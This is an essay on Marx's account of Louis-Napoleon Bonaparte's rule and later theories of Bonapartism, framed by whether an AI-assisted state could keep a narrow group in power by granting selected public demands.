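# Marx's Bonapartism and AI-enabled power concentration: can granting some public demands entrench a narrow ruling group?

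## What is Bonapartism, and what question does it raise about AI?

Bonapartism is rule by a leader who appears to stand above the classes, claims to speak for the whole people and governs through a strong executive. The word comes from the Bonaparte family, which included two French emperors. Napoleon I took power in a military coup in 1799. His nephew, Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, was the elected president of a republic when he overthrew it in December 1851, and a year later he became Napoleon III. Political theorists who use the word mostly have the nephew in mind, because of Karl Marx's long essay *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), which appeared within months of the nephew's coup. (18 Brumaire was the date of the first Napoleon's coup in the revolutionary calendar.) Marx set out to explain how "a nation of thirty-six millions" could fall to a man he considered a mediocrity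 and a swindler. He looked for the answer in the conflicts between French social classes and in the way Bonaparte courted each of them in turn.

The case is newly relevant because governments can now use AI to watch their populations, read their complaints and settle some of them. A ruler who knows what people want, and can grant the demands that require little sacrifice, might calm opposition without giving up any power. Whether this works is an empirical question, and the French events are the first evidence to examine.

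### France from 1848 to 1852

At the beginning of 1848 France was a monarchy under Louis Philippe, and only a small number of propertied men could vote. The opposition wanted to extend the vote somewhat. In February the dispute turned into street fighting in Paris. The National Guard, a citizens' militia, stood aside, the army put up little resistance, and the king fled. A provisional government of liberals, republicans and socialists took over and declared a republic. The workers who had fought for it expected a "social republic", which would change the conditions of labour as well as the form of government. Most of the country did not, and the Constituent Assembly that met on 4 May, after national elections, reflected that majority.

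In June the workers of Paris rose against the Assembly and lost. By Marx's partisan count, more than three thousand were killed after the fighting was decided, and another fifteen thousand were deported without trial. He wrote that the financiers, the industrialists, the middle class, the shopkeepers, the army, the clergy and the countryside all sided with the Assembly, while the workers stood alone. The defeat of the June Days, as historians call the rising, broke the most radical movement in France about six months before Louis-Napoleon became president.

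The Assembly then wrote a constitution, and the historian Éric Anceau (2009), in *Le coup d'État du 2 décembre 1851*, traces the later coup partly to its design. All adult men would elect a single legislature for three years and a president for four. Neither had a lawful way to win a conflict with the other, because the president could not dissolve the legislature and the legislature could remove him only for high treason. The president also could not run for a second consecutive term. Changing any of these rules took three votes, a month apart, each with a three-quarters majority.

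Louis-Napoleon, who had twice tried to overthrow the monarchy and had spent years abroad, won the presidential election of December 1848 with 74 percent of the vote. General Cavaignac, who had governed since the June Days, won 19.5 percent. Marx read the result as a revolt of the peasants against everyone else. The historian Frederick de Luna, in *France*, an entry on the election in Ohio University's online encyclopedia, agrees that peasants supplied most of the majority but finds strong support in every other class. In Paris, Louis-Napoleon did best in the working-class districts. He therefore took office with many supporters whose wishes could not all be met, and he had hardly any allies in the legislature.

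After left-wing candidates won by-elections in Paris in March 1850, the conservative majority passed a law on 31 May that required voters to have lived three years in one place. Workers had to prove this with a certificate from their employer. By Marx's count, the law cut the electorate from ten million to seven million. Anceau notes that the president and the Assembly agreed on this measure. They quarrelled over the small favours the president kept proposing on his own initiative, including higher pay for non-commissioned officers, a loan bank for poor workers and pardons for some of the men deported after June 1848.

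Louis-Napoleon's term as president was to end in the spring of 1852. A petition to change the constitution gathered nearly 1.5 million signatures, and on 19 July 1851 the Assembly voted for the change by 446 to 278, 97 votes short of the required three quarters. By 20 August the president and a handful of associates had settled on a coup. In October, after the coup was postponed, he asked the Assembly to repeal the voting law he had accepted the year before. The Assembly refused by seven votes.

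On the night of 1–2 December 1851, soldiers occupied the centre of Paris and police took the leading deputies from their beds. In the morning, posters announced that the Assembly was dissolved, Paris was under a state of siege, and all men could vote again. On 4 December, troops put down the resistance in Paris and fired on bystanders along the boulevards. Uprisings followed in the provinces, many of them by peasants, and the authorities arrested about 26,000 people.

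The new ruler then asked the country to approve in a plebiscite, a yes-or-no vote on a single proposal. On 20 and 21 December, more than 7.4 million of some 8 million voters said yes, according to the Fondation Napoléon's *Les "2-Décembre" napoléoniens* (2019). A second plebiscite in November 1852 produced over 7.8 million votes for a hereditary empire, and on 2 December Louis-Napoleon became Napoleon III. Macmillan's textbook chapter *France's Second Republic* gives the two results as 92 and 97 percent. It is hard to know how much of this was consent, because many opponents were in prison or abroad and voters had no other candidate to choose. But Louis-Napoleon had won 74 percent in an open contest three years before the first plebiscite, so he was already popular.

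### The classes in Marx's account

Marx used "class" to mean, roughly, people who share an economic position: what they own and how they make their living. He thought that political loyalties grow out of that position more than the people who hold them realise. His best example is the two royalist factions in the Assembly: the Legitimists, who wanted to restore the Bourbon dynasty, and the Orleanists, who wanted to restore Louis Philippe's family. He argued that "two different kinds of property" kept them apart (*Eighteenth Brumaire*, Oregon State University's selection for students). The Legitimists represented great landed estates, and the Orleanists represented finance and industry. He accepted that old memories, friendships and sincere convictions tied individuals to one royal house or the other, but he thought those feelings arose from material conditions.

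For Marx, the bourgeoisie is the class that owns capital: bankers, industrialists, large merchants and, by 1848, big landowners, who he thought had come to run their estates as businesses. Its politicians formed the "party of Order", the conservative majority that passed the voting law. Shopkeepers and other small proprietors make up the petty bourgeoisie, which sided with the Assembly in June 1848 and drifted towards the workers afterwards. The proletariat consists of people who own no productive property and live by selling their labour. In France, its political strength was then mostly in Paris.

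The largest class, however, was the small-holding peasantry, families who worked their own plots and whose title to the land dated from the first Revolution and Napoleon I. Many were by now deep in mortgage debt. They also led Marx to refine what he meant by a class. Peasants were a class in that millions of families lived in the same way and had interests that set them against other classes, but not in the full sense, because each family worked alone, knew few people beyond the village and belonged to no national organisation. "They cannot represent themselves, they must be represented," he wrote. A full class therefore needs both common interests and some means of acting on them together. A ruler can leave those interests unchanged and still greatly affect the class's ability to act together.

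Unlike the other groups, the lumpenproletariat has no common place in production. The word joins "proletariat" to the German *Lumpen*, which meant rags and then a person in rags. Marx coined it in *The German Ideology*, according to a glossary note published by the City University of New York. His list of its members in Paris includes discharged soldiers, pickpockets, gamblers, beggars and porters, but also ruined sons of the bourgeoisie and a few men of letters. He thought they shared the habit of living off other people's work. Bonaparte's agents organised some of them into the Society of December 10, officially a charity, whose members cheered him on his tours and beat up republicans.

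Much of this is invective, and a historian would want better evidence about who the Society's members were. But Marx identified a real group when he extended the label to the president's entourage, men with debts and no fixed position who gained a lot from the coup. They are an example of a narrow ruling group, which need not be a class. The term means the small set of people who control the state's main decisions or receive most of the benefit from them.

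### The encyclopedia definition and what it leaves out

A common encyclopedia definition of Bonapartism, attributed to Marx, only partly matches what he wrote in 1852. In that definition, army officers hostile to a revolution take power from the people who made it, then use "selective reformism to co-opt the radicalism of the masses". In doing so, they preserve and disguise the power of a narrower ruling class.

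The opening suits the first Napoleon, a general, better than Louis-Napoleon, a civilian president. Louis-Napoleon needed the army and brought several generals into the plot, but conservatives controlled the Assembly he dispersed, and revolutionaries had been losing to it for years. He also did not come to power by absorbing radicalism. The republican government had suppressed the Paris workers with cannon and deportation in 1848, and Marx regarded conservative peasants, who wanted to keep their holdings, as Louis-Napoleon's real base.

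The larger difference is that in the encyclopedia version reform works, because the masses get something and calm down. Marx described a ruler who tries to please one class after another and "uniformly arrays all of them against him", because "he cannot give to one without taking from another". When Marx finished the essay in March 1852, before the Empire began, he expected the concessions to fail.

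The last part of the definition, about a "narrower ruling class", has more support. Marx described politics after June 1848 as a series of victories for "order" that each left fewer people in charge. But he also wrote that under Louis-Napoleon the state seemed to have made itself independent of every class, including the bourgeoisie whose property it protected. That makes it hard to say who the narrower ruling class was, and the definition doesn't address this. It is safer to treat the idea that selective reform protects a narrow group as a separate hypothesis, which Marx's essay suggests but also partly contradicts.

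### Responsiveness and accountability

The hypothesis depends on the distinction between responsive and accountable government, which is easy to lose in practice. Suppose a city repairs every pothole within two days of a resident reporting it, but holds no elections, and no court or council can dismiss the mayor. Its government is responsive because it does what residents ask, but it is not accountable because nobody has the power to punish or remove those who run it. If the repair crews stop coming, residents can only send in more reports.

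Residents of such a city might reasonably be content because the roads are good. They might even prefer it to a neighbouring city that holds elections but has terrible roads. The problem is that the mayor can fix every pothole and still refuse requests he dislikes, such as publishing the paving contracts, which his brother-in-law holds. Selective responsiveness means that the ruler chooses which demands to grant and which to refuse.

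Bonaparte's restoration of the vote in 1851 shows that a ruler can grant a public demand, even a political one, without giving the public much power. Millions of men had lost the vote, and he answered a real grievance by giving it back. Under the constitution of 1848, their votes had elected an Assembly that made the laws and that the president had no right to dissolve. The restored vote decided far less under the constitution of January 1852, which gave Bonaparte a ten-year term and let him dissolve a legislature that had only slight powers.

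### A chain with four links

The hypothesis is that a ruler can keep a narrow group in power by responding selectively to public demands. This requires four things to be true.

1. The ruler learns what people want. This can fail, because people hide their opinions when honesty is dangerous and officials prefer to send good news upwards.
2. He grants some of it. This can fail if concessions cost too much, if force is cheaper, or if each gift has to come out of another group's pocket.
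3. The concessions weaken organised opposition. This can fail if people accept the benefit and carry on organising, or learn from it that pressure works.
4. The weakness of the opposition keeps the narrow group in power. This can fail if the group falls to a lost war or to rivals inside the palace, or if it has to admit others to a share of power after all.

One episode from the week of the coup shows the whole chain on a small scale. Marx relates that Bonaparte's first decrees abolished the secret ballot and required voters to sign their names beside a yes or a no. This alarmed the shopkeepers and the bourgeoisie, and on the evening of 4 December several legions of the National Guard promised to come out against him. That night he had posters put up restoring the secret ballot. The next morning the shopkeepers and the bourgeoisie stayed at home, believing they had won their point.

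Marx was sure that the concession kept people indoors. But troops had fired on the boulevards the day before, and fear would have had the same effect. Most of the evidence on this subject is open to the same doubt, because rulers who make concessions usually employ police and soldiers too. A long reign therefore does not by itself confirm the second or third link. Better tests compare places where rulers granted demands with similar places where they refused.

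AI could affect how a government learns of grievances, settles them, divides its opponents and stays in power. A government that uses AI for a substantial part of its surveillance, administration, communication or coercion (an AI-assisted state) could learn of grievances from millions of complaints and messages, with fewer officials in between to distort them, and could settle many of the small ones at little expense. It might also use these records to identify the few people who hold an opposition together, then buy off or obstruct them and leave everyone else alone. By Marx's count, Bonaparte depended on about half a million officials and as many soldiers, and he had to keep them paid and reasonably happy. A ruler who could hand much of their work to machines would have fewer people to satisfy, and perhaps less reason to make concessions to anyone.

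## How does the ruler in Marx's account hold power?

In Marx's account, Bonaparte ruled because no class could rule in his place. By the time of his coup in December 1851, the workers had been defeated, the bourgeoisie wanted order more than a parliament, and the peasants could not act together. Bonaparte also commanded a very large state apparatus, and he tried to please each class in turn with gifts. Marx thought the class stalemate and the state apparatus explained why the coup succeeded, but he expected the gifts to ruin Bonaparte.

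### The bourgeoisie gives up its parliament

In the summer of 1849 bourgeois politicians controlled both the legislature and the ministry. Two and a half years later the president shut the legislature and jailed its leaders, and most property owners let him. Marx's explanation, in chapter IV of the *18th Brumaire*, starts from parliament's dependence on open argument. When deputies debate and decide matters by majority vote, newspapers and clubs take up the debate, and majorities outside the chamber expect to decide matters too. After 1848 this worried property owners because Paris kept electing the left.

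The conservatives responded by condemning as "socialist" the liberties they had once praised as liberal, such as a free press and the right of petition. Marx mocked them for calling even a railway socialist if it was built where there was already a canal. He thought they were right that these freedoms helped other classes attack their rule, but wrong to think they could suppress the freedoms and keep a parliament that depended on them. He concluded that their class had to "forfeit the crown", or give up political power, to save its wealth.

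Chapter VI of the *18th Brumaire* gives evidence that business owners outside parliament had already turned against their own deputies. Banks held part of their capital in government bonds, whose price fell at any sign of disorder and recovered when the president won a dispute with parliament. Three days before the coup, the London *Economist* called him "the guardian of order". Voters in manufacturing districts publicly rebuked deputies who had opposed him. The departmental councils, on which the richer bourgeoisie sat, almost unanimously supported changing the constitution, and bourgeois juries sent journalists to prison for attacking his ambitions.

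Trade had also been poor since late February 1851, and business owners blamed the quarrel between the president and the Assembly. Marx instead blamed overproduction across the world market. English merchants were failing in the same months, and French trade began to recover in mid-October, just when rumours of a coup were most widespread. If he was right, many people gave up parliament in the hope of ending a slump it had not caused.

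The verdicts and the council votes show that many owners preferred a strong executive to their own representatives. Marx tends to write as if the whole bourgeoisie had made this choice, but he also reports that one section of it wanted Bonaparte to leave office on time and General Cavaignac to replace him. The new government quickly turned on the owners who had favoured a strong executive. It closed their newspapers, watched their salons and disbanded their National Guard. On 4 December the army shelled the house of a Monsieur Sallandrouze, who by Marx's account had clapped loudest when Bonaparte promised manufacturers "tranquillity" nine days earlier.

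### A million people on the payroll

Bonaparte inherited the state apparatus he used. Marx argued that absolute monarchs had begun it by transferring powers from nobles and towns to paid officials. The Revolution abolished the separate powers of provinces and cities, and Napoleon I completed the system. Later governments enlarged it by taking over matters that people had once settled among themselves, even a village's bridge or schoolhouse. Each party that won power treated the apparatus as the main prize, so none dismantled it.

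The bourgeoisie had reasons to leave the state apparatus alone. State posts gave an income to members who could not live on profits or rents, and the conservative majority needed police and prefects (the government's chief officials in the departments) to hold down the left. The Assembly therefore kept strengthening an executive it did not control. In November 1849 Bonaparte replaced the ministers whom the conservatives trusted with his own. In January 1851 he dismissed General Changarnier, who commanded both the Paris garrison and the National Guard and had promised to protect the deputies.

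Bonaparte courted the soldiers more directly. At army reviews in October 1850 he served them champagne, cold poultry and garlic sausage, and part of the cavalry shouted for Napoleon and the sausages. According to the *18th Brumaire*, he took 25 million francs from the Bank of France for the coup, bribed General Magnan with a million and gave each soldier fifteen francs and drink. Marx names no source for those sums, and he was hostile to Bonaparte. But the army undoubtedly obeyed the president and ignored the deputies.

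Marx thought that under the earlier regimes this apparatus had prepared the way for the bourgeoisie's rule or had served it, but that under the second Bonaparte it seemed "to have made itself completely independent". Later Marxists built theories of the state on that remark. Marx qualified it almost at once, because he thought Bonaparte still represented the peasants. He also pointed to the officials, an "artificial caste" of people who had no common place in the economy and would lose their living if the regime fell. One of Bonaparte's first financial measures restored their salaries to the old level and created new posts that involved little work. They were his most dependable supporters, and their salaries were a continuing expense.

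### A base that cannot organise

Officials and soldiers could keep Bonaparte in office, but most of his more than seven million votes had to come from the peasants. Marx explains their support in the best-known passage in the book. A small holding, he argues, leaves no room for division of labour or for science. The family produces most of what it uses, so it deals with nature more than with other people, and poverty and bad roads keep it at home. Marx describes the nation as the sum of these similar but unconnected families, grouped into villages and departments, "much as potatoes in a sack form a sack of potatoes".

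Marx concluded that because the peasants could not send representatives whom they controlled, their representative also had to be their master, with unlimited power to protect them from other classes and send them "rain and sunshine from above". A man named Napoleon suited this role because the first Napoleon had confirmed the peasants' title to their land. Small holdings also suited a large bureaucracy. With the local nobility gone, officials could deal with millions of similar households in the same way, and younger sons whom the farm could not feed sought government jobs.

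The provincial risings after the coup were a problem for this account. The editors' notes to an online edition of the *Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* list risings in nearly twenty departments, involving small-town artisans, workers and shopkeepers as well as peasants. Marx replied that Bonaparte represented the conservative peasant, who wanted to keep his plot, and not the revolutionary one. This is hard to test, since any peasant who voted yes can count as conservative and any who rebelled as revolutionary. But Marx also made one good observation in support of his view, that even in the most left-wing departments most peasants voted openly for Bonaparte because they believed the Assembly had stopped him from helping them.

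Marx also attributed the peasants' disorganisation to political repression, with farming only part of the cause. During the republic some peasants had begun to act for themselves. Village schoolmasters argued against the priests, and elected mayors defied the prefects. The conservative government put the schoolmasters under the clergy and the mayors under the prefects, set up a network of informers and sent troops against villages that resisted. By the time Bonaparte took power, his predecessors had already worked to keep the peasants scattered.

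### The friend of every class

Bonaparte had to play several roles. He presented himself to the middle class as the defender of property, but he owed his position to having broken that class's political power. Marx saw that protecting its wealth would tend to restore that power, so Bonaparte had to keep breaking it. He promised to make the peasants and workers happy, though only within a society in which other people owned the capital. He also remained chief of the Society of December 10, his own followers, who expected to get rich.

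Bonaparte had started making offers before the coup. Marx dismissed the earlier proposals, such as extra pay for non-commissioned officers, as "money as a gift and money as a loan". In 1850 there was also a lottery with gold bars as prizes. The organisers put seven million tickets on sale at a franc each and said the profits would ship Parisian vagabonds to California. In the *18th Brumaire*, Marx calls it a fraud in which up to twenty tickets carried the same number. He also thought it had a political use, because "golden dreams were to supplant the socialist dreams" of the Paris workers, who were paying for the distraction themselves. This is the closest the book comes to describing a ruler who absorbs radicalism.

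### Who paid for each gift

In one paragraph of chapter VII, Marx lists the measures of early 1852, and nearly every one creates a difficulty that the next has to solve. To make industry prosper, Bonaparte first granted many licences to build railways, and insiders used their knowledge of the grants to speculate on the stock exchange. No capital appeared for building the railways, so the government obliged the Bank of France to lend against railway shares, which put the risk on the Bank. Bonaparte's circle also wanted to use the Bank for private gain, so they had to keep it friendly. They excused it from publishing its weekly report, which left anyone who dealt with the Bank knowing less about its condition.

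Bonaparte next started public works to give people jobs, which had to be paid for with taxes. To relieve the taxpayers, he cut the interest on government bonds from 5 percent to 4½. This hurt the middle class, so he halved the wine tax for them, since they bought in bulk, and doubled it for everyone else, who bought in small quantities. A labourer on the public works might therefore have lost part of his new wage to the higher wine tax.

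The government also dissolved the workers' existing associations while promising them miraculous ones in the future. The promise cost the treasury nothing, and the workers lost the only organisations through which they could have made Bonaparte keep it.

The peasants were the largest class in the country and had elected Bonaparte, but they got the least from his list of measures. He planned mortgage banks for them, though Marx thought more credit would only push them further into debt and pass their land to larger owners. The banks did not open. Bonaparte wanted to use them to make money from the estates he had confiscated from the Orleans family, investors refused to take part on those terms, and the plan "remains a mere decree".

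Contemporary reports support much of this, although Marx overstated some details. He said that the retail tax on wine doubled, but the *New Zealand Spectator and Cook's Strait Guardian*, summarising the budget decree in August 1852, reported a 50 percent increase. Like Marx, it reported that duties on drink entering the towns fell by half. The London weekly *The Spectator* described the same shift of the tax burden from drinking at home to drinking in public houses.

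The bond conversion is the best-documented link. The bonds, called *rentes*, paid interest forever unless the state bought them back. In a conversion, the state let each holder choose between full repayment, at 100 francs, and a new bond that paid less. Someone who exchanged 1,000 francs in old bonds for new ones would receive 45 francs a year instead of 50. The Spectator estimated that holders would lose a total of 18.5 million francs a year.

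Marx called the measure an attack on the *rentiers*, people who lived on interest, but according to critics reported in The Spectator, a very large proportion of the bondholders were working people. They had kept their money in savings banks until 1848, when the provisional government seized the deposits and gave them 5 percent bonds instead. The measure was meant to spare the taxpayer, but it also took money from some of the poor.

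Rich bondholders lost too, and they had been able to prevent this for decades. In *Aristocratic Privilege. Exploiting “Good” Institutions*, Oosterlinck, Ureche-Rangau and Vaslin (2019) calculate that the state could have made the same conversion in May 1825 and saved 19.7 million francs a year. The elected chamber usually voted for conversion, and the upper house, whose members the king appointed, usually stopped it. Many of those members could pass on their seats only if they owned property with a guaranteed income. For sixty members whom the historians traced, the 5 percent bonds supplied on average 85 percent of the income the law required.

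Bonaparte converted the bonds "by a stroke of his pen", in the words of The Spectator, less than four months after the coup. This is good evidence for Marx's claim that the executive had become independent of the wealthy, at least of wealthy bondholders. But circumstances had already changed before the coup. The revolution of 1848 had abolished the old upper house and set off a crash in bond prices, which made conversion impossible for a time. Oosterlinck and colleagues add that the new Senate included many bankers and industrialists, and that cheaper public debt fitted Bonaparte's plans for industry. The conversion cost bourgeois bondholders money, but other members of their class had reason to welcome it.

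The 1852 budget gives an idea of how tight money was. The Spectator put the saving from the conversion at only nine million francs, presumably because the lower rate applied to only part of the year. Against this it set increases of seven million for the army, twelve million for the navy and fourteen million for extraordinary works, plus "a host of new salaries". The three increases came to 33 million francs, which was more than three times the saving but only a small part of the 1,430 million the state planned to spend. The reports disagree on whether there was a shortfall. The printed totals imply a surplus of 19 million francs, while the finance minister estimated a deficit of 14 million.

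The *New Zealand Spectator* reports that Bonaparte issued the whole budget by decree just before the new legislature was due to meet, so no elected body had a say in it. The finance minister explained that the deputies would have needed another month or two to examine it. Bonaparte could therefore decide by himself who would gain and who would lose from it.

### Why Marx expected the gifts to fail

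Marx concluded from these cases that Bonaparte could not give to one class without taking from another, which is a claim about limited funds. He said that Bonaparte would have liked to steal the whole of France to make a present of it to France. The people around Bonaparte also took a percentage each time money changed hands, so the classes together got back less than they had paid.

An example with invented figures shows how this could turn every class against the ruler. Suppose there are three classes, and each year the ruler takes 100 francs from one, lets his friends keep 10 and gives 90 to another. He rotates the classes so that each pays once and receives once over three years. Each class is then 10 francs poorer, and the friends have 30 francs. Every class has received a gift to be grateful for but also has good reason to want the arrangement to stop.

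The example also shows that the rule would fail if money came in from outside, because the ruler could then give without taking. Marx said the first Napoleon did this, since plunder and newly opened markets abroad repaid the peasants' taxes "with interest". His nephew in 1852 had no conquests to draw on. Economic growth might have the same effect, and Marx reported some evidence for this, though it counts against his own argument. When the Assembly took the vote away from millions of men in May 1850, the Paris workers did not rise. Marx attributed this partly to the timid advice of their democratic leaders, but also to a splendid year for trade, in which the workers had full employment and settled for "momentary" comfort. If one good year could keep them quiet while they lost the vote, a ruler who presided over many good years might hold power quite securely.

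Some concessions take nothing from another class because they do not cost money. The best example is the secret ballot, which Bonaparte restored during the night of 4 December 1851, two days after he had abolished it. The shopkeepers and the bourgeoisie then stayed at home. In a letter of December 1851, printed in *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1851*, Marx's friend and collaborator Friedrich Engels told him that by all reports the concession had worked on many workers as well.

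Even so, the ballot cannot fully explain those days. The police had arrested the workers' barricade commanders on the first night. Marx added that the workers were unwilling to fight behind the Montagnards, the democratic deputies of the left, because they remembered June 1848, June 1849 and May 1850. In May 1850, those deputies had preached calm while the Assembly took away the workers' vote. Marx also thought a serious rising would have reconciled the bourgeoisie with the army. The ballot may have mattered most to people who had something to lose and wanted a reason to stay indoors. It is still the book's clearest example of a concession followed by the end of resistance, and it fits badly with Marx's general verdict that concessions make enemies.

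People can also hate a government for a long time without being able to remove it. Marx wrote that after the coup all the classes knelt before the rifle butt, "equally powerless and equally mute". To argue that hatred would bring down the regime, he needed some reason to think it would lose the support it relied on.

Marx reckoned that French peasants paid as much interest on their mortgages as the British government paid on its national debt, and they paid taxes besides. He thought the small holding itself was ruining them, because each division of the land left smaller plots and larger debts. Bonaparte had come to power as the protector of small holdings, so he could not attack the cause of the peasants' ruin, and Marx expected his remedies to "burst like soap bubbles". In his view, the peasants' natural allies were the workers in the towns, because the peasants' creditors were now the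 urban owners of capital.

In the first edition, of 1852, Marx predicted that the disappointed peasant would lose faith in his small holding, the state built on it would fall, and the workers' revolution would gain the "chorus" it had lacked. He dropped those lines when he revised the book in 1869, leaving only the prediction that the state collapses as small-holding property decays. The later version is vaguer because it no longer depends on the peasants changing their minds.

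Marx expected this kind of rule to end in disorder. The ruler has to keep the public's attention with constant surprises, a small coup every day, which unsettles the business owners who wanted quiet. Some people become willing to tolerate a revolution, and others start to want one. On the last page, Marx predicts that when Bonaparte puts on the emperor's mantle, the statue of the first Napoleon will crash from its column in Paris.

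### Conditions and predictions to check in other states

Marx wrote about one country over about four years, but his argument can be restated in terms that apply elsewhere. The first four items below are conditions, and the last three are predictions to expect only if those conditions hold.

1. No class is able to govern. Workers have tried to take power and lost, and property owners openly prefer a strong executive to their own representatives. If one class firmly controls the executive, this is a different kind of regime.
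2. The ruler's largest group of supporters is numerous and unorganised. One would look for weak parties, unions and local associations, and also ask whether the government broke them up.
3. A great many people draw their income from the state and would lose it if the ruler fell. Their number can be counted, and so can their share of the budget.
4. Funds are limited, so that for each benefit one can name the group that paid. Conquest, mineral wealth or fast growth would loosen this condition, and concessions that cost nothing fall outside it.
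5. Policy swings back and forth. A group that receives a favour soon bears a new burden, often to pay for a favour to somebody else.
6. Opposition spreads to groups that have received benefits. If the recipients become lasting supporters instead, Marx was wrong about the effect of concessions.
7. The regime collapses, probably after its mass supporters stop believing that the ruler can protect them. Marx set no date for this, and without one the prediction can never fail, because any surviving regime may simply not have fallen yet. Bonaparte's lasted until 1870, so a fair test needs a time limit fixed in advance.

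## Whom does such a ruler serve?

Bonaparte's early measures favoured one class and then another, and Marxists have argued ever since about who really benefited. Some say it was the owners of capital, others an old order that needed time to adapt, and others mainly Bonaparte and his circle. Nobody can check the claim that concessions keep a narrow group in power without first identifying that group.

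### Capital without capitalists in office

In 1852 Marx thought that Bonaparte protected the wealth of the bourgeoisie while breaking its political power. He returned to the subject in *The Civil War in France* in 1871, after Prussia had defeated the Empire and the workers of Paris had set up a revolutionary government, the Commune. He wrote that the Empire had promised each class something different. It would free the workers from a parliament that openly served the rich, and keep the rich safe from the workers. It claimed to rest on the peasants, and it offered everyone national glory. Marx argued that the Empire was the only possible government at a time when the bourgeoisie had lost the ability to rule the nation and the workers had not yet gained it.

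In 1852 Marx expected Bonaparte to throw business into confusion, but in 1871 he wrote that industry and commerce had grown to "colossal dimensions" once the bourgeoisie no longer had politics to worry about. This growth is the best evidence that the owners of capital were the real beneficiaries, since they became richer despite losing their parliament. It is not conclusive, because other European economies grew in the same years under quite different governments.

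Marx also wrote that the Empire had ruined the shopkeepers, tradesmen and merchants of Paris. He blamed financial fraud and the government's help in concentrating capital in fewer hands. He was defending the Commune and wanted to explain why much of the Paris middle class had sided with it, so he had a motive to exaggerate. But if he was even partly right, Bonaparte served large owners at the expense of small ones, so "capital" is too broad a name for the group that gained.

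### An arbiter with a client

Engels gave a more general answer in *The Origin of the Family, Private Property and the State* (1884). He thought the state normally belongs to the economically dominant class, but that in exceptional periods the warring classes are so nearly equal in power that the state gains some independence as an "apparent mediator". His examples were both French Empires, Bismarck's Germany, and the absolute monarchies of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, which balanced the nobility against the bourgeoisie.

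A ruler can act against either of two opposing sides if each fears the other more than it fears him. A ruler whose freedom depended on this balance would want to preserve it, so he ought to help whichever side was losing. But in December 1851, when the workers were clearly the weaker side, Bonaparte arrested their commanders and dissolved their associations.

Engels had given a different account in 1865. He wrote that Bonapartism was necessary in a country where small peasants outnumbered the workers, and where the capitalists, the petty bourgeoisie and the army had already defeated the workers in a great struggle. Workers who have just lost such a struggle are hardly equal to the winners. Marx's 1871 version fits France better because it requires only that neither class could govern.

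Engels wrote that Bismarck balanced capitalists against workers and fleeced both for the benefit of the Junkers, Prussia's landed nobility. Someone who looked only at the two classes in conflict would conclude that Bismarck served neither, and would miss the group that was gaining.

### Reform in small doses

The Italian communist leader Antonio Gramsci, writing in Mussolini's prisons, used the word "Caesarism" for a situation in which two opposing forces are so evenly matched that further conflict would destroy both, and a third party steps in to arbitrate (*Gramsci Reader*). He called Caesarism progressive if it helps the progressive force to win, though with compromises, and regressive if it helps the other side. He counted Julius Caesar and Napoleon I as progressive and Napoleon III and Bismarck as regressive.

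In Gramsci's account, Napoleon III was able to take power because France's dominant class had split into quarrelling factions. That class was only temporarily weak, and the existing form of society could still develop, so he served the social order more than any particular set of owners. Classifying a ruler this way requires knowing which force was progressive and how far the old order could still develop. Gramsci admitted that only the history of each case could settle this, so his categories are better for describing past regimes than for predicting what a new one will do.

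Gramsci's idea of passive revolution, in which rulers make changes from above to avoid a revolution from below, is more useful here. After 1815, he argued, European governments met the demands of the French Revolution "by small doses, legally, in a reformist manner". This preserved the position of the old feudal classes, avoided land reform, and kept most people from gaining the kind of political experience that the French had gained in their revolutions.

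This is closer to the encyclopedia definition of Bonapartism than to anything in Marx's 1852 essay, because here selective reform does protect an old elite. The protection does not depend on workers' gratitude. Workers who win a shorter day by striking also gain a union, some experienced leaders and the knowledge that they can strike again, none of which they get when the shorter day comes by decree.

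Gramsci thought that fascist Italy might be another example. The state was taking a larger part in organising production while leaving private profit alone. He thought the scheme's success mattered less than the "period of expectation and hope" it created, especially among small proprietors in town and country. A promise might therefore have some of the effect of a concession, at least until people stopped believing it.

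Gramsci also noticed easier methods than reform. He wrote that Italian parties were easy to break up through "corruption and absorption of the few individuals who are indispensable". He called modern Caesarism "more a police than a military system" because the dominant order has to keep its opponents constantly weak, which one victory in the streets cannot do. These are interpretations of a few European cases, and he did not test them against countries where rulers refused reform.

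### Autonomy as the normal condition

The Greek-French theorist Nicos Poulantzas went further in *Political Power and Social Classes* (1968). He argued that every capitalist state has relative autonomy: it can act against the wishes of the dominant class while still protecting the order that class depends on. His reasoning, quoted in Viewpoint Magazine's *Bernstein in Seattle* (2016), was that the ruling class consists of competing groups, such as bankers, manufacturers and landowners, and a state that obeyed one of them could not organise the rule of them all. Destasio, in *Unità e autonomia relativa dello Stato*, describes Poulantzas's state as a place where these groups reach an unstable compromise.

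Bonaparte's bond conversion hurt rich bondholders but suited industrialists. A government that took orders from bondholders would not have done it.

The British political scientist Ralph Miliband was Poulantzas's best-known critic. In *Poulantzas and the Capitalist State* (1973), Miliband agreed that states always have this kind of relative autonomy, but asked "how relative is relative?" and what makes the autonomy greater or smaller. He thought Poulantzas could not answer because Poulantzas defined state power as the power of a particular class, which left the state with no power of its own to use autonomously.

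Poulantzas and Miliband also disagreed about what Engels meant. Poulantzas relied heavily on an 1866 letter in which Engels called Bonapartism the real religion of the modern bourgeoisie and a "semi-dictatorship" its normal form of government. Miliband (1973) restored a clause that Poulantzas had cut, in which Engels made an exception for countries such as England, where an oligarchy governed for the bourgeoisie in return for good pay. Miliband thought the bourgeoisie turned to Bonapartism only as a last resort, when instability threatened the whole social order.

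Poulantzas had written that a parliament is no "closer to the people" than a dominant executive, since both belong to a capitalist state. Miliband answered that German communists had seen no real difference between the Weimar Republic and the Nazi regime, and that this error contributed to the deaths of millions. If every government serves the same class in the same sense, it is hard to say what people lose when they can no longer remove their rulers. Poulantzas replied in *The Capitalist State* that the terms Miliband applied to his method, such as "structuralism", were vague. That may be fair, but Miliband's question about degrees of autonomy does not depend on those terms.

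### The ruler and the people he has to pay

The simplest answer is that the ruler serves himself and his followers. Marx gave some evidence for this when he described the percentages that Bonaparte's circle took whenever money changed hands, but he did not make it central to his theory. Miliband (1983), in *State Power and Class Interests*, thought that Marxists in general had neglected the point. People who hold power usually want to keep it, and thousands of senior officials depend on the state for their salaries and status. He described the state and the capitalist class as partners with separate concerns, and he did not think the state was always the junior partner.

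Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains whom a ruler serves by his wish to stay in office rather than by class. The selectorate is everyone who has at least a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. He gives its members just enough to stop them from joining a rival, and he can keep or spend the rest as he likes. He therefore wants the coalition to be as small as possible.

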